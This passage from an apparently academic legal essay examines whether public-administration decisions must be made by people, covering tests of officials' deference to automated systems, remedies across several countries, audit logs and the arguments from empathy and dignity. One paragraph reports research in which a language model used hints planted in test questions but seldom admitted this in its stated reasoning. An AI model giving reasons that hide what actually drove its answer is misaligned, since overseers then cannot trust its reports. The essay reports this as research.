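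Planted errors work best when there is a right answer. If the law lets an officer waive a debt for hardship, two conscientious officers may disagree about the same family, and the office cannot fairly count either of them as wrong. For discretionary decisions, the office needs a test that shows how much the machine's output influenced the officer.

### Deciding before seeing the output

One such test, which the Dutch data protection authority recommends, has people decide before they see the machine's answer. *AI adoption by human experts* (Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich, 2026) used this method with 372 Danish family doctors. The doctors chose a diagnosis and treatment for imaginary patients with possible urinary infections, then received a test result and decided again. The researchers told some doctors that the result was an AI prediction and others that it came from an ordinary dipstick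 test, but kept its accuracy the same.

A benefits office could randomly select 200 files and hide the system's result until the officer has recorded a decision. On the remaining files, the officer would see the result first, as usual. The office could then compare how often the officer agrees with the system in each group:

| | Agreement when deciding first | Agreement when seeing the result first | Difference |
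|---|---|---|---|
| Careful officer, good system | 97% | 99% | 2 points |
| Passive officer, bad system | 78% | 99% | 21 points |

Both officers still have an override rate of 1% in ordinary work. But seeing the machine's result changes at least 21 of every 100 decisions by the passive officer, compared with at least 2 by the careful one. The office can find this out without knowing which decisions are right, so the method also works for discretionary powers. The 200 files would take 40 hours at 12 minutes each.

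The difference shows that the system influenced the officer, which is not always bad, since it may have found a payslip that she overlooked. The office could show her the system's result after she has recorded her decision, and ask her to explain any change of mind. She has used the system as a source of information if she points to the payslip, but she has let it decide for her if she can say only that the computer recommended a refusal.

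Officers who know they are taking part in a test may also work harder than usual. An office could reduce this problem by hiding the result on a few files every week, until deciding first becomes an ordinary part of the job.

### The effect on each duty

Deference weakens oversight because it lowers the share of errors that people correct. The passive officer leaves 192 of the system's 200 errors uncorrected and adds two of her own, so the office would gain far more from a better program than from her supervision.

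A better program would not help the office satisfy a reserve of humanity, because an officer who signs whatever the program proposes is still involved in name only.

Algorithm aversion has nearly the opposite effect. A recruiter who ignores a fair AI because she prefers applicants of her own nationality has certainly made the decision, so she satisfies any rule that a person must decide, but she makes the outcome worse. A reserve therefore also needs ordinary protections against human prejudice, such as anti-discrimination law and a right of appeal.

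In a review of 41 policies that rely on human oversight of government algorithms, the American scholar Ben Green concluded that people are generally unable to do what these policies require. He also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, and that agencies should have to show that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. The experiments with caseworkers and recruiters support his conclusion about people's abilities, but the bail trial suggests that it may not apply to judges. Requiring agencies to show that oversight works would be sensible in either case, since an office can test its own staff with planted errors at modest cost.

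### Responsibility and reasons

A defender of reserves could accept all this evidence and reply that accuracy was never the main point. Even an official who often defers to the machine can answer for the decision and give the claimant reasons.

Responsibility is a weaker argument for a reserve than it looks. Rules of attribution already make the authority answer for a refusal, so a reserve adds only an individual official, who may not feel responsible. Each Greek teacher entered the final grade personally, yet Goulas and colleagues found that the teachers' views of the AI's ability and responsibility explained more than half of the AI label's effect on harsh grades. The teachers gave these views after grading, so this finding is less certain than the effect itself. In the Joint Research Centre's follow-up interviews, professionals also put their company's interests ahead of their own view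 of fairness.

Officials might check more carefully if they knew they would have to defend each decision in person. None of these experiments tested that directly, and a test would be useful.

The argument about reasons is better, because an official can change her mind when a claimant disputes her reasons. But this works only if the reasons are her own, not a model's that she merely signed. So the reply is a good reason to have a reserve, but it doesn't justify nominal involvement under one.

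Public opinion is unlikely to reveal whether officials review a machine's answer carefully or merely approve it. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments in which 7,651 people judged the fairness of sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions. Participants considered an algorithm's decisions less fair than a person's. This gap disappeared when a person reviewed the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the person hardly scrutinised it. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. An office could therefore keep much of the public's trust while its officers sign refusals they have barely read.

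## What happens to a decision that no person took?

When the law requires a person to make a decision and an office lets a computer make it instead, the decision usually remains in force until someone challenges it successfully. People often have only a month or two to bring a challenge, and they have to argue about how the office made the decision without having seen it happen.

The defect can have four legal results. Suppose a country reserves benefit decisions for officials, but a program refuses one claim and grants another without anyone reading either:

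| Result | The person refused | The person granted the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| No decision exists | Still has a pending application and can demand a decision | Has nothing to rely on |
| The decision is void | Can ignore the refusal, often long after the normal deadline | Has no right to the money |
| A court can annul it | Must challenge it in time, or the refusal becomes final | Normally keeps the benefit |
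| An official cures it | Has a valid refusal, now with a human decision behind it | Keeps the benefit |

Before this year's reform, Austria's procedure act required a person to approve a decision, and Austrian courts have long held that no decision exists without that approval. The lack of a decision can help a refused applicant, who can usually complain to an administrative court about the delay after six months. But it can hurt someone who received a favourable letter, as happened to Joseph Pintarich when the Australian court found that nobody had decided to waive his interest.

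Invalidity can help people long after a decision, as it helped Gerry Adams, but it would be drastic in an office that automates thousands of decisions. If all 9,500 unread decisions in the imaginary benefits office were void, the people it had paid would have no right to the money. Annulment avoids this because usually only people unhappy with a decision ask a court to annul it.

### Germany: unlawful but rarely void

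German law mostly follows the annulment model. Ludwigs and Velling (2023) argue in *Vollautomatisierte Verwaltungsakte im deutschen Recht* that a fully automated act issued without legal permission, in breach of section 35a, is still a real administrative act and not a sham. In their view, the legislature added the section partly to make clear that a computer's act is a real administrative act.

They also do not think such an act is normally void. Universität Bonn's *Der fehlerhafte Verwaltungsakt* explains to law students that the general test for voidness considers both how serious a defect is and how obvious it is. Because partial automation is hard to distinguish from full automation, a breach of section 35a will seldom be obvious enough. Gerrit Hornung, whose commentary Ludwigs and Velling cite, makes an exception for especially gross breaches, such as when an authority automates a plainly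 unsuitable procedure and produces openly discriminatory decisions.

The usual result is therefore an unlawful act that a court can annul. According to lecture slides from Universität Hamburg, such an act still takes effect, and it becomes permanently binding once the deadline for challenging it has passed. The deadline is normally one month, or one year if the authority failed to explain how to object. A claimant who learns two years later that no official read the file will usually be too late.

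Even a claimant who objects in time may gain nothing. Ludwigs and Velling treat section 35a as a rule of procedure, so a court may disregard a breach that clearly made no difference to the result. For a bound power, this can leave the rule with little effect. Proving that a computer alone refused the claim doesn't help a claimant whose income really was above the limit.

When a decision is discretionary, the defect is one of substance as well as procedure. If a program refuses to waive a debt for hardship, for example, nobody has weighed the hardship. Ludwigs and Velling, again following Hornung, say that an authority cannot cure this failure to exercise discretion. German procedural law lets an authority add to its considerations during a lawsuit, but not weigh the case for the first time then.

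### A signature that cured the notice

An official can, however, make a new decision before the case reaches court. VGH München's *Keine Befreiung von der Rundfunkbeitragspflicht aus Gewissensgründen* (2021), a ruling by Bavaria's highest administrative court, concerned someone who refused on grounds of conscience to pay the public broadcasting fee. The broadcaster sent two computer-generated payment notices in the summer of 2016. The claimant objected, and in June 2017 an employee reviewed the notices and rejected the objection in a signed decision. The claimant then argued that the original notices were void because no law at the time allowed full automation.

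The court treated the notices and the objection as a single procedure that ended with an employee's decision on the individual case, so it did not consider the notices fully automated. Even if they had been void, it held, the signed ruling had cured them. It did not decide whether the automation had been lawful. The court emphasised that whoever decides an objection has the same powers as the original decision-maker and may substitute their own reasons and exercise of discretion. This is compatible with Ludwigs and Velling's view, because the official who decides the objection makes a new decision rather than just approving the old one.

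This rule is sensible if the employee really considers the case. The court called the review comprehensive, but its judgment does not describe what the employee read or how long the review took. If a signature is enough, an authority can automate all its decisions and have someone sign rulings for the few people who object.

The legislature has since settled the dispute for these notices by expressly permitting broadcasters to automate them from June 2020. A court found that permission sufficient in Gesetze Bayern's *Erfolglose Klage gegen die Festsetzung von Rundfunkbeiträgen* (2026).

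German claimants cannot count on damages either. Ludwigs and Velling write that unlawful automation is not enough, and that the claimant has to show that the authority culpably broke a duty owed to them and that this caused a loss. For instance, a program might fail to pass an unusual case to an official, and the delay might cost the claimant money.

### Spain and Italy

Ponce Solé says a Spanish judge should first check whether a reserve of humanity applies, because a reserve limits the authority's power to automate. If the authority has breached one, he would have the court decide case by case whether the decision is void, voidable or merely irregular. This leaves claimants unsure how long they have to challenge it, because ordinary appeals have deadlines but the authority can review a void act at any time.

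He is more definite about the safeguards in Article 41, such as naming a supervisory body in advance. In his view, an automated decision results from two linked procedures. The authority first approves the system and its safeguards, and later applies the system to a particular person. If the authority never approves the safeguards, it has skipped the first procedure, so he considers the individual decision void. He would also consider it void if the authority approved only some of the safeguards.

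If the authority names a supervisory body that cannot supervise, Ponce considers the approval voidable. Its invalidity should then make the individual decision invalid too. Under his theory, a parent refused a school-meal subsidy could win because nobody was properly supervising the program, even if the law did not reserve the decision for a person.

The deadline for challenging the approval could have passed before the parent applied for the subsidy. Without a solution to this, Ponce's rule would mostly help people who read official gazettes and so learn of approvals in time. He suggests treating the approval as one step in a procedure that ends only with the individual decision, so that the parent could challenge both together.

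Article 14 of Italy's Law 132 sets no consequence for a decision that breaks it, so the general rules on administrative acts apply. An unlawful act is void if it lacks an essential element and is otherwise usually voidable. A person normally has 180 days to ask a court to declare an act void and 60 days to seek annulment. TAR Lazio doubted that an algorithm's work was administrative activity, so it would have had good reason to find an essential element missing. The Council of State later viewed algorithms as an authority's tools, which fits annulment better.

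della Cananea (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards*, discusses an imaginary teacher, Caio, who loses out to lower-ranked colleagues much as the real Italian teachers did. Caio challenges the secrecy of the source code and of the criteria, and also complains that no person oversaw the result, at least at the end. della Cananea notes that some legal cultures call this the "human reserve".

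If the law reserves the assignment for an official, Caio can also argue that nobody decided his case. But under Italy's own harmless-error rule, a court may not annul a bound decision for a procedural fault if the result clearly could not have been different. Caio's best evidence may therefore be the lower-ranked colleagues, because they suggest that the algorithm got his assignment wrong.

### Breach of a duty of oversight

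Regulators enforce the AI Act's duty of oversight mainly against the provider or deployer. Once the duty applies, a company that breaks it can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms. Each member state decides to what extent its own public authorities can be fined. Regulators can also order a provider to correct a system or take it off the market. An affected person can complain to the regulator, but no rule in the Act undoes an individual decision because oversight was poor.

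Suppose a regulator finds that the benefits office never monitored its program and orders it to start. Next month's claimants should get better decisions. But the 285 or so people who received wrong decisions outside the sample last month still have them, unless they appeal or the office reopens their files. A reserve of humanity, by contrast, gives each of those people a ground for challenging their own decision, but it doesn't make the office repair the program.

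National law can provide for annulment when a reserve is breached, as in Ponce's theory for Spain, but it can also fail to do so. Breaching Article 22 of the GDPR exposes an organisation to fines of up to €20 million or 4% of turnover, orders to stop and claims for compensation, but the article does not specify whether an automated refusal by a public office is void. A national court has to decide this under its own administrative law.

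### The stockyard cases

All these remedies assume the claimant can prove that no person decided. But courts have long been reluctant to investigate what officials were thinking, and the US Supreme Court explained why in a series of cases about livestock.

In 1933 the US Secretary of Agriculture, Henry Wallace, set the maximum fees that agents could charge for selling animals at the Kansas City stockyards. The law required a full hearing, and the agents sued, alleging that Wallace had relied on what his staff told him without hearing or reading the evidence. In *Morgan v United States* (1936), the Supreme Court held that this, if true, would make the order invalid, because "the one who decides must hear". Chief Justice Hughes explained that assistants could collect and summarise the evidence, but that to "hear" a case, the person deciding it had to consider the evidence and arguments.

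The case went back to the lower court, where Wallace testified that he had read parts of the bulky record to get a general sense of it. In 1938 the Supreme Court set the order aside because the agents had not had a fair chance to answer the government's case. But it added that courts should not probe the Secretary's mental processes if he had given the hearing the law required.

The Court made this point more forcefully in *United States v Morgan* (1941). By then Wallace had issued a new order, and the agents' lawyers had questioned him at length about how he had studied the record and consulted his staff. Justice Frankfurter wrote that the questioning should never have happened, because nobody may question a judge in that way and he thought administrators deserved the same respect.

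The 1936 case therefore requires an official to consider the evidence, but the 1941 case makes it hard to prove that the official failed to do so. Under the exception the Court left in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v Volpe* (1971), a court may question officials who made formal findings if there is a strong showing of bad faith or improper behaviour, and it may need to question officials who made none.

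Frankfurter's concern applies much less to computer records. A court can read a log of when an official opened a file without asking what she thought. But American courts normally review only the record that the agency compiled for its decision, and an agency may leave the logs out. A claimant might then need evidence of bad faith to get the logs that would reveal it.

### A visa refused in Ankara

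A Canadian court faced a similar problem in *Haghshenas v Canada* (2023). A visa officer in Ankara had refused a man a work permit because the officer was not satisfied that he would leave Canada when the permit expired. According to the Canadian Immigration Lawyers Association (CILA), the man argued that AI had made the decision through a program called Chinook. Justice Brown of the Federal Court rejected this because the evidence was that a visa officer had decided. He also held that the use of AI was irrelevant, since the court's task was to review whether the officer's decision was fair and reasonable.

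If the officer did decide, the first answer is right and would satisfy a reserve of humanity. But CILA's *Federal Court of Canada Jurisprudence on the Use of Assisted Decision-Making Tools* points out that nobody had explained to the court how Chinook works, and that the government did not rebut the applicant's claims about it in its written arguments. The second answer is also incomplete, because a judge can find reasons reasonable without knowing whether the officer thought of them.

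The applicant may well have been wrong about the technology. The International Bar Association's *Chinook and the limits of automation in Canadian immigration decision-making* reports the immigration department's position that Chinook displays information in a more convenient form and neither makes nor recommends decisions.

Even a program that recommends nothing can make thoughtless decisions easier. The legal blog Meurrens on Immigration quotes an affidavit about Chinook's features, which include a refusal-note generator. A message warns officers that the program does not replace reviewing documents, and asks them to write an individual note if the generated one does not reflect their reasons. An officer in a hurry might still accept a note that is only roughly right. A court could not tell from the name on the refusal whether that happened. It would need to know whether the officer used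 the generator and which documents the officer opened.

### 1.2 seconds per claim

A case from American health insurance shows how much people can learn from such records. In March 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna, a large insurer, used a system to flag mismatches between a patient's diagnosis and the tests or treatments that Cigna would pay for. Cigna's doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022 they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total.

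Cigna disputed the report, saying that the process sped up payment for common, inexpensive treatments and that patients had already received the care. But whether a patient has been treated has no bearing on whether a doctor considered the claim, and no doctor can read a medical file in about a second.

However, the average does not show whether a doctor decided a particular claim. A doctor who spent two minutes on one claim in every hundred and no time on the others would also average 1.2 seconds. One patient in a hundred would then have received a quick human decision, and identifying that patient would require a log for each claim.

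California responded with SB 1120, which took effect in January 2025. Under it, software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may decide that care is unnecessary. State regulators may also inspect insurers' software. But the law sets no minimum time per claim, so an insurer could argue that a doctor who signs a batch has made every decision in it. The law also does not cover many large employers' self-funded health plans, which federal law largely shields from state insurance rules.

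Other states have since passed similar laws with different wording:

- In Nebraska, an algorithm may not be the sole basis for denying care as medically unnecessary.
- In Arizona, a medical director must review each such denial individually, use independent medical judgement and not rely solely on someone else's recommendation.
- In Texas, an automated system may not make such a denial "wholly or partly", though insurers may use one for administrative support and fraud detection.

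Arizona's law addresses batch signing most clearly because it describes what the doctor must do. The Texas wording may go further and also prohibit some recommendations, depending on when a court thinks a system has "partly" made a denial.

Patients have also sued under the terms of their insurance. In March 2025, a federal judge in California allowed some claims against the insurer Cigna to continue. The health plans had promised that a medical director would decide whether treatment was necessary, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna's process broke that promise. A month earlier, a judge in Minnesota had let contract claims proceed against UnitedHealth, another insurer, over software that predicted how long patients would need care after leaving hospital. UnitedHealth's documents had said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. A private contract can therefore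 create something close to a reserve of humanity, which customers can enforce without a regulator.

### Which records would settle it

No single record proves that a person decided, but several together can come close:

| Record | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time on file | That the official had no time to consider the case | The file may be open while the official is at lunch |
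| Access log | Which documents the official opened, and whether before the result took effect | Opening a document is not the same as reading it |
| Drafts, with the model version and prompts | Who first proposed the outcome and each reason | The official may have decided before asking for a draft |
| Changes made | That the official corrected or added something | A careful official may agree with every word |
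| Reasons noted before seeing the output | The official's own view of the case | The note may be careless or copied |

These records are better at ruling out a human decision than proving one. If an official signed a refusal two seconds after it appeared and never opened the file, she almost certainly did not make the decision. If she had the file open for 20 minutes and wrote a note about the claimant's sick child before she saw the draft, a court can be fairly confident that she made the decision herself.

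An office might not keep such records unless the law requires it to. Huck (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Administrative Law*, finds that German law does not regulate whether authorities must document model versions, system parameters or prompts. The federal government has been testing AI agents in 17 municipalities since March 2026, on matters including naturalisation and housing. Huck argues that an official who signs an AI draft without reviewing it gives reasons only in form, because German law requires the reasons that actually led to the decision. He is right, but a court can't tell whether the stated reasons are the actual ones if all it has is the signed letter.

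Huck also worries that many German authorities run AI on American platforms, whose owners may have to give data to the US government. He concludes that these authorities have no sovereign audit trail. This is a serious confidentiality concern, but a German court can still read the log even if an American agency can too. Losing access to the log would matter more here, and an authority can guard against that by keeping its own copy.

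### Who should have to prove it

In *Haghshenas*, the applicant's claims about the software failed even though the government had not rebutted them. In the Uber case, the Amsterdam appeal court put the burden of proof on the company, which is fairer to claimants because they usually have only a letter as evidence.

Spanish equality law is a useful model for dividing the burden of proof. As Ponce Solé notes, someone who alleges discrimination must first present well-founded indications of it, and the other side must then justify what it did. A court could apply the same approach to a reserve of humanity. The claimant might point to a refusal issued at three in the morning, identical wording in several letters, or more decisions in a day than the staff could have read. The authority would then have to produce records made at the time, and if it had none, the court would find that no person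 had decided.

Ponce also wants the authority to explain in its reasons what effect the system had and, if an official made the final decision, why the official accepted or rejected the system's suggestions. It should not be enough for the official to say only that they agreed with the system. A fuller explanation would help claimants see whether they have a case before they pay a lawyer.

Authorities could object that courts normally presume officials do their jobs, and that thousands of claimants might demand logs in the hope of finding a mistake. Requiring claimants to first show some indication of a mistake would limit such demands, and software can easily log access to files. The rules on harmless errors would also stop many claims over bound powers, where the result was right anyway. Shifting the burden of proof would matter most for discretionary decisions, where nobody can be sure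 that an official would have reached the same result.

Officials themselves raise the more troubling objection that a log detailed enough to prove someone considered a case also lets a manager see who works slowly. Officials under pressure to close files faster will consider them less carefully. An authority could reduce this risk by barring managers from using the logs to appraise staff, and by deleting them once nobody can challenge the decision.

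## Are there good reasons to reserve decisions for people?

There are good reasons to reserve some decisions for people, but they apply to fewer decisions than many defenders of the reserve of humanity want. They are strongest for discretionary decisions that involve a moral judgement about someone, such as whether a family in hardship should have to repay a debt. They are much weaker for bound powers, where claimants mainly need the office to get the facts and the law right.

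A reserve is burdensome to follow and hard to enforce, so its defenders need to show what it adds. Some argue from ability, claiming that machines lack something a good decision requires, while others argue from status, claiming that a person should decide even if a machine would do it equally well. Advances in technology are less likely to undermine an argument from status, but anyone who makes one has to explain why claimants should sometimes accept a slower or less accurate decision.

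### Empathy, explanation and reasons

Ponce Solé thinks machines lack capacities that discretionary decisions need. He accepts that they process far more information than officials and can reduce both human bias and unwanted differences between officials' decisions.

One reason is empathy, which he defines as understanding other people's difficulties and adapting to them. He distinguishes it from favouritism, because seeing a case from several points of view helps an official to be impartial. Spanish law requires an authority to weigh every relevant factor, and he thinks these include a claimant's poverty, disability or honest mistake. A machine can imitate concern, but it does not fall ill, grow old or die, so he thinks it cannot put itself in the place of someone who does.

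Another human ability is abductive inference, which means reasoning from a puzzling fact to the explanation that best accounts for it. For example, if a claimant's income falls to nothing every August, an official might guess that she works in a school kitchen, and then check. Ponce Solé argues that machines can apply rules or extend patterns from examples, but cannot make such guesses, which draw on common sense and experience of life.

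He also argues that authorities cannot justify a discretionary decision made by a machine-learning system if nobody can follow how the system reached it. Such a decision would be arbitrary and therefore unlawful.

Ponce Solé based all this on the technology of 2023, which he did not expect to change in the short or medium term. He left open whether machines might one day have real empathy, and mentioned a proposal by the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio to give machines a sense of their own vulnerability.

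### Tests of newer systems

The claim about abduction is out of date. Medical diagnosis is a standard example of abduction, because a doctor looks for the illness that best explains the symptoms. In 2025, Microsoft researchers tested a system built on language models with 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system chose its own questions and tests, and its most accurate version found the right diagnosis in about 85% of cases. Experienced doctors, working without colleagues or reference books, averaged about 20%.

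Language models also apply legal rules well. In 2025, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Some versions of the case made the defendant more sympathetic, and some had a precedent that supported the lower court. GPT-4o followed the precedent and ignored the sympathetic details, while sympathy swayed the judges. In a 2026 follow-up on which state's law applied to an accident, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while 61 federal judges had done so about half the time.

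For a bound power, these results support using the machine. They are harder to interpret for a hardship waiver, which exists so that someone can respond to a family's troubles. Sympathetic details did not sway GPT-4o, even when the researchers prompted it to act more like a human judge. But those details had no legal bearing on the appeal, so a model might still give proper weight to a sick child where the law makes hardship relevant. The judges' behaviour is also a problem for Ponce Solé's position, because it suggests that people do not reliably keep empathy separate from favouritism.

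Models can recognise feelings without having them. In another 2025 experiment, by psychologists in Switzerland, six language models averaged 81% on standard tests of emotional intelligence, compared with 56% for people. A claimant with a sick child needs the decision-maker to notice the illness and give it the right weight, and a machine might do that without feeling anything. In *Artificial Intelligence and Administrative Discretion*, Covilla (2024) similarly replies to Ponce Solé that part of what Ponce Solé calls empathy is already required by the ordinary duty to examine the facts in context.

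The argument about reasons has also changed, because machines can now write reasons easily, though those reasons may be wrong. Pasquale mentions two American federal judges whose staff used AI to draft orders that misquoted state law and named people who had nothing to do with the case. He also describes a plan in Nevada to have a Google system draft rulings on unemployment benefits, which would cut the work from three hours to five minutes. A human referee would still sign each ruling, but would have little time to find such mistakes.

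A model's stated reasons can also be correct without being the ones that produced its answer. In 2025, the AI company Anthropic put hints about the right answer into test questions. When its model Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. Newer models may do better, but an office should not assume that they do.

Covilla points out that officials' stated reasons also do not always reflect their true ones, which may be political. A model is easier to test than an official, who cannot forget a hospital letter after reading it. An office can remove the letter from the file and run the case through the model again a hundred times. If the result never changes, the letter probably made no difference, even if the draft cites it.

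Pasquale objects that a language model is "merely a next-token predictor", meaning that it produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. This describes how the model works but does not show how well it reasons. He argues more persuasively that a model has never experienced anything like the trouble a refusal might cause. But if the model weighs that trouble correctly, its lack of experience matters only if there is something wrong with being judged by a machine, which is an argument from status.

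### Precaution

Ponce Solé also relies on the precautionary principle, under which authorities should limit a potentially harmful technology while its risks are uncertain. Such caution is reasonable when an office has no good evidence about its program. As he notes, a programming error can affect many more people than one official's bad decision.

However, a precaution should come with a way to end it. A legislature could ask a panel to compare officials' decisions with the program's on the same 200 old hardship cases, without telling the panel which decisions were the program's. If the panel found the program's decisions and reasons at least as good as the officials', and tests found no serious bias, little would remain of the argument from ability. The legislature should then lift the reserve unless there is another justification for it.

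### Dignity

In the passages of his book that Scarselli quotes, Gallone argues that it is unacceptable for a moral being to be subject to the judgement of something that cannot make moral judgements. He considers consciousness a precondition for morality, and describes it as awareness of oneself, of others and of the consequences of one's actions. His objection would therefore apply however accurate a machine was, though it might not apply to a conscious one.

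Gallone connects this to human dignity, which he sees as a foundation of the Italian constitution. Scarselli supports him with the records of the assembly that drafted the constitution. In 1946, after twenty years of fascism, both Catholic and Communist delegates wanted the new state to serve the person. Scarselli believes that this principle holds against any threat, including computers, which the delegates did not have in mind.

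Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, thinks a human decision can be less dignified than a machine's. In a passage quoted in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, by the law professor Cary Coglianese, Huq describes having a powerful stranger air your flaws and rank you in a hurry, perhaps out of dislike. A machine is at least impersonal, so someone in a small town, for example, might well prefer it to having a neighbour who works at the benefits office read about their debts.

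This is a good reply if dignity depends on how the claimant feels, because then claimants should choose. *The right to human decision*, a paper on the law and ethics of such rights, distinguishes a right to contest a machine's decision before a person, a right to opt out of having a machine decide, and a rule that excludes machines from certain decisions. Huq's example supports the right to opt out over the rule of exclusion. To justify a reserve, Gallone needs to argue that the state owes people a human judge whether or not they want one, much as a court must give reasons even to someone who will never read them.

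Taken literally, Gallone's principle would also rule out practices that are widely accepted. *Discretion in the Automated Administrative State* (McCann, 2023) mentions that British Columbia can allocate hunting permits by lottery. Nobody thinks that this insults the losers. Some legal systems even treat an authority's failure to reply as a refusal. But a lottery does not judge anyone, whereas an office that refuses a hardship waiver tells a family that their troubles are not bad enough to excuse the debt. The principle is persuasive for judgements like that one, and much less so for a calculation of income.

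### The officials in the Italian constitution

Gallone also argues from the constitution's text. Article 97 provides for officials with their own powers and responsibilities, and generally requires public bodies to recruit employees through competitions. Article 98 puts public employees at the exclusive service of the nation, and Article 54 requires people entrusted with public functions to perform them with discipline and honour. Under Article 28, officials are directly liable for acts that violate rights. De Luca writes that the drafters meant this responsibility to help make public power legitimate. Since a program cannot take an oath, act with honour or pay damages, Gallone concludes that the constitution requires an administration made up of people.

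The conclusion is sound, but it does not clearly establish that each decision is reserved for a person. In 1947 only people could hold office, so the drafters had no reason to consider whether a person had to make every decision. Honourable and liable officials could still let a program refuse claims under their supervision. The Council of State has even found a reason to automate in Article 97, because the article also requires sound and efficient administration.

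Gallone's reading works better where liability depends on a personal choice. If an official refuses a waiver out of spite, the family can sue that official under Article 28. But if a program refuses it, the only officials involved may be the committee members who approved the software two years earlier and had never heard of the family. The state would still be liable, but no official would have personally wronged the family.

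### Democratic accountability

Voters choose a government, ministers direct officials, and officials answer to ministers for what they do. Officials may be unable to answer for a program that nobody understands. *The Automated Administrative State* describes an American state agency whose officials admitted in court that they did not know how their system worked. They often lacked the expertise to detect its errors, and had missed some that the plaintiffs found. A federal court ordered the agency to stop using the system. The article points out that agencies are supposed to exist because they have expertise and discretion that legislatures lack.

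That agency needed competent oversight more than it needed decisions reserved for people. *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (2025) argues that well-designed AI can support officials' moral agency without taking responsibility away from them. The bureaucracy can then remain democratically legitimate as long as everyone responsible answers to elected officials. If so, a minister could answer to parliament for automated benefit decisions just as for those made by officials.

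A reserve has one democratic advantage that oversight may not provide, because people who must each take part in a bad policy have more chances to resist it than people who only check that a program runs as intended. If a minister quietly told an office to reject every hardship claim, a programmer could carry out the order in an afternoon. If sixteen officials had to decide the claims, all of them would have to cooperate, and any of them could object or grant a deserving claim. Robodebt is a reason not to rely on this too much, since staff under pressure to meet targets let many wrong notices go out.

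### Officials who shelter behind the machine

McCann argues that when a legislature grants discretion, citizens have a right to have that discretion exercised, but not to a particular outcome. Legislatures grant discretion because they know they cannot foresee every case. They expect the people who meet those cases to work out what the law should mean and to commit themselves to the result. McCann thinks an algorithm, which does not cry or die, cannot do this, even if it accurately predicts what an official would have decided.

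He also worries that front-line staff may abdicate responsibility to the algorithm. Ponce Solé similarly says that officials would feel a very human temptation to shelter behind the machine's decisions. Officials already blame rules, committees and superiors, but a machine is especially easy to blame because it cannot contradict them.

A reserve can make this worse if officials comply with it only formally. Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) use the term "agency laundering" for using a technology to obscure one's moral responsibility and avoid accounting for bad results. An office that has officials sign refusals without reading them does something similar in reverse by using a person's signature to hide that a machine decided. Openly automating the refusals would be more honest, since claimants would at least know what to complain about. McCann's argument therefore supports a reserve only if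 officials have the time and freedom to decide.

McCann's own example of good practice may fall short of that. A trained algorithm recommends whether an animal charity should let someone adopt a dog. An employee reads the recommendation, looks at the parts of the form the algorithm highlighted and scans the rest for any reason to disagree. McCann thinks the employee has exercised discretion. That is true if she asks herself whether this home would suit this dog, but if she only looks for mistakes in the recommendation, she is checking the algorithm's decision.

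### No doctrinal bar to automation

Other Spanish lawyers see much less of a problem with automating discretionary decisions. Ponce Solé quotes Eduardo Gamero Casado, who finds no doctrinal objection to it where the law does not expressly prohibit it. Discretion exists so that an authority can adapt to circumstances, and Gamero thinks designing a good system may be the best way to do that. Alejandro Huergo Lora agrees that an authority can, in theory, use AI where it has discretion.

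The usual reply is Ponce's point about fettering. English law lets an authority adopt a policy for using its discretion, as long as applicants can argue that the policy should not apply to them. This reply is strong against a program with fixed rules but weaker against a language model, which can read an argument nobody anticipated and change its answer. Gamero's position has therefore become easier to defend since he published it in 2023.

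But Gamero and Huergo are discussing what the law allows. Even if they are right, a legislature can still reserve hardship waivers for people, and the arguments from dignity and responsibility might persuade it to.

Covilla takes a position between Ponce and Gamero. He would let a program choose which fruit sellers a city inspects, because officials already make that choice based on patterns in past violations or on a hunch. He would limit such automation to decisions that do not affect fundamental rights. His distinction is useful because it shows that "discretion" covers both predictions and moral judgements, and reserving decisions for people helps much more with moral judgements.

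### A right to a better decision

Huq makes the most systematic case against a general right to a human decision. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, examines four possible grounds for one and rejects them all:

- **Accuracy.** Where people and machines can do the same task, machines often make fewer errors overall.
- **The interests of the person affected.** People want to take part and to give reasons, but existing law often lets the state act without hearing them personally.
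- **The quality of the decision.** Critics say that machines neither consider individuals nor give reasons, but officials often give none either, for example when police stop someone in the street.
- **Effects on society.** Automation may shift power in harmful ways, but Huq does not think that this justifies a general right to a human decision.

Huq would instead give people a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", with protections for due process, privacy and equality. One of his examples is Flint, Michigan, which had an effective computer program for finding defective water pipes. In 2018, under pressure from residents, the city returned to human judgement and found far fewer defective pipes. Coglianese agrees, and expects that people may one day demand a right to a machine's decision when it is better than a human one. His evidence includes a version of ChatGPT that passed the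 American bar exam in 2023, and the newer tests support him more strongly.

Lobel (2024), in *Automation Rights*, adds that the law often requires a human most strictly where the stakes are highest, despite evidence that automation works well in high-stakes fields such as health care and transport. This is a serious problem for rules like Canada's, which reserve decisions for people because of the decisions' effects. The risk of a disastrous error is a reason to choose whoever makes fewer errors, and that may be the machine.

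Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, reply that the flaws of human decisions do not automatically justify machine ones, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. Huq partly agrees. He says the state should not use machines for ethical or otherwise morally charged judgements, or where there is nothing suitable to predict. Deciding whether to grant a hardship waiver involves a moral judgement. For now, both Huq and Gallone would want a person to make that decision, Huq because of the limits of the technology and Gallone because of what people are owed.

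Huq also admits that he offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate, so he cannot completely answer someone who thinks legitimacy depends on personal participation. His article therefore weakens arguments from ability more than arguments from status.

### Cost, delay and inconsistency

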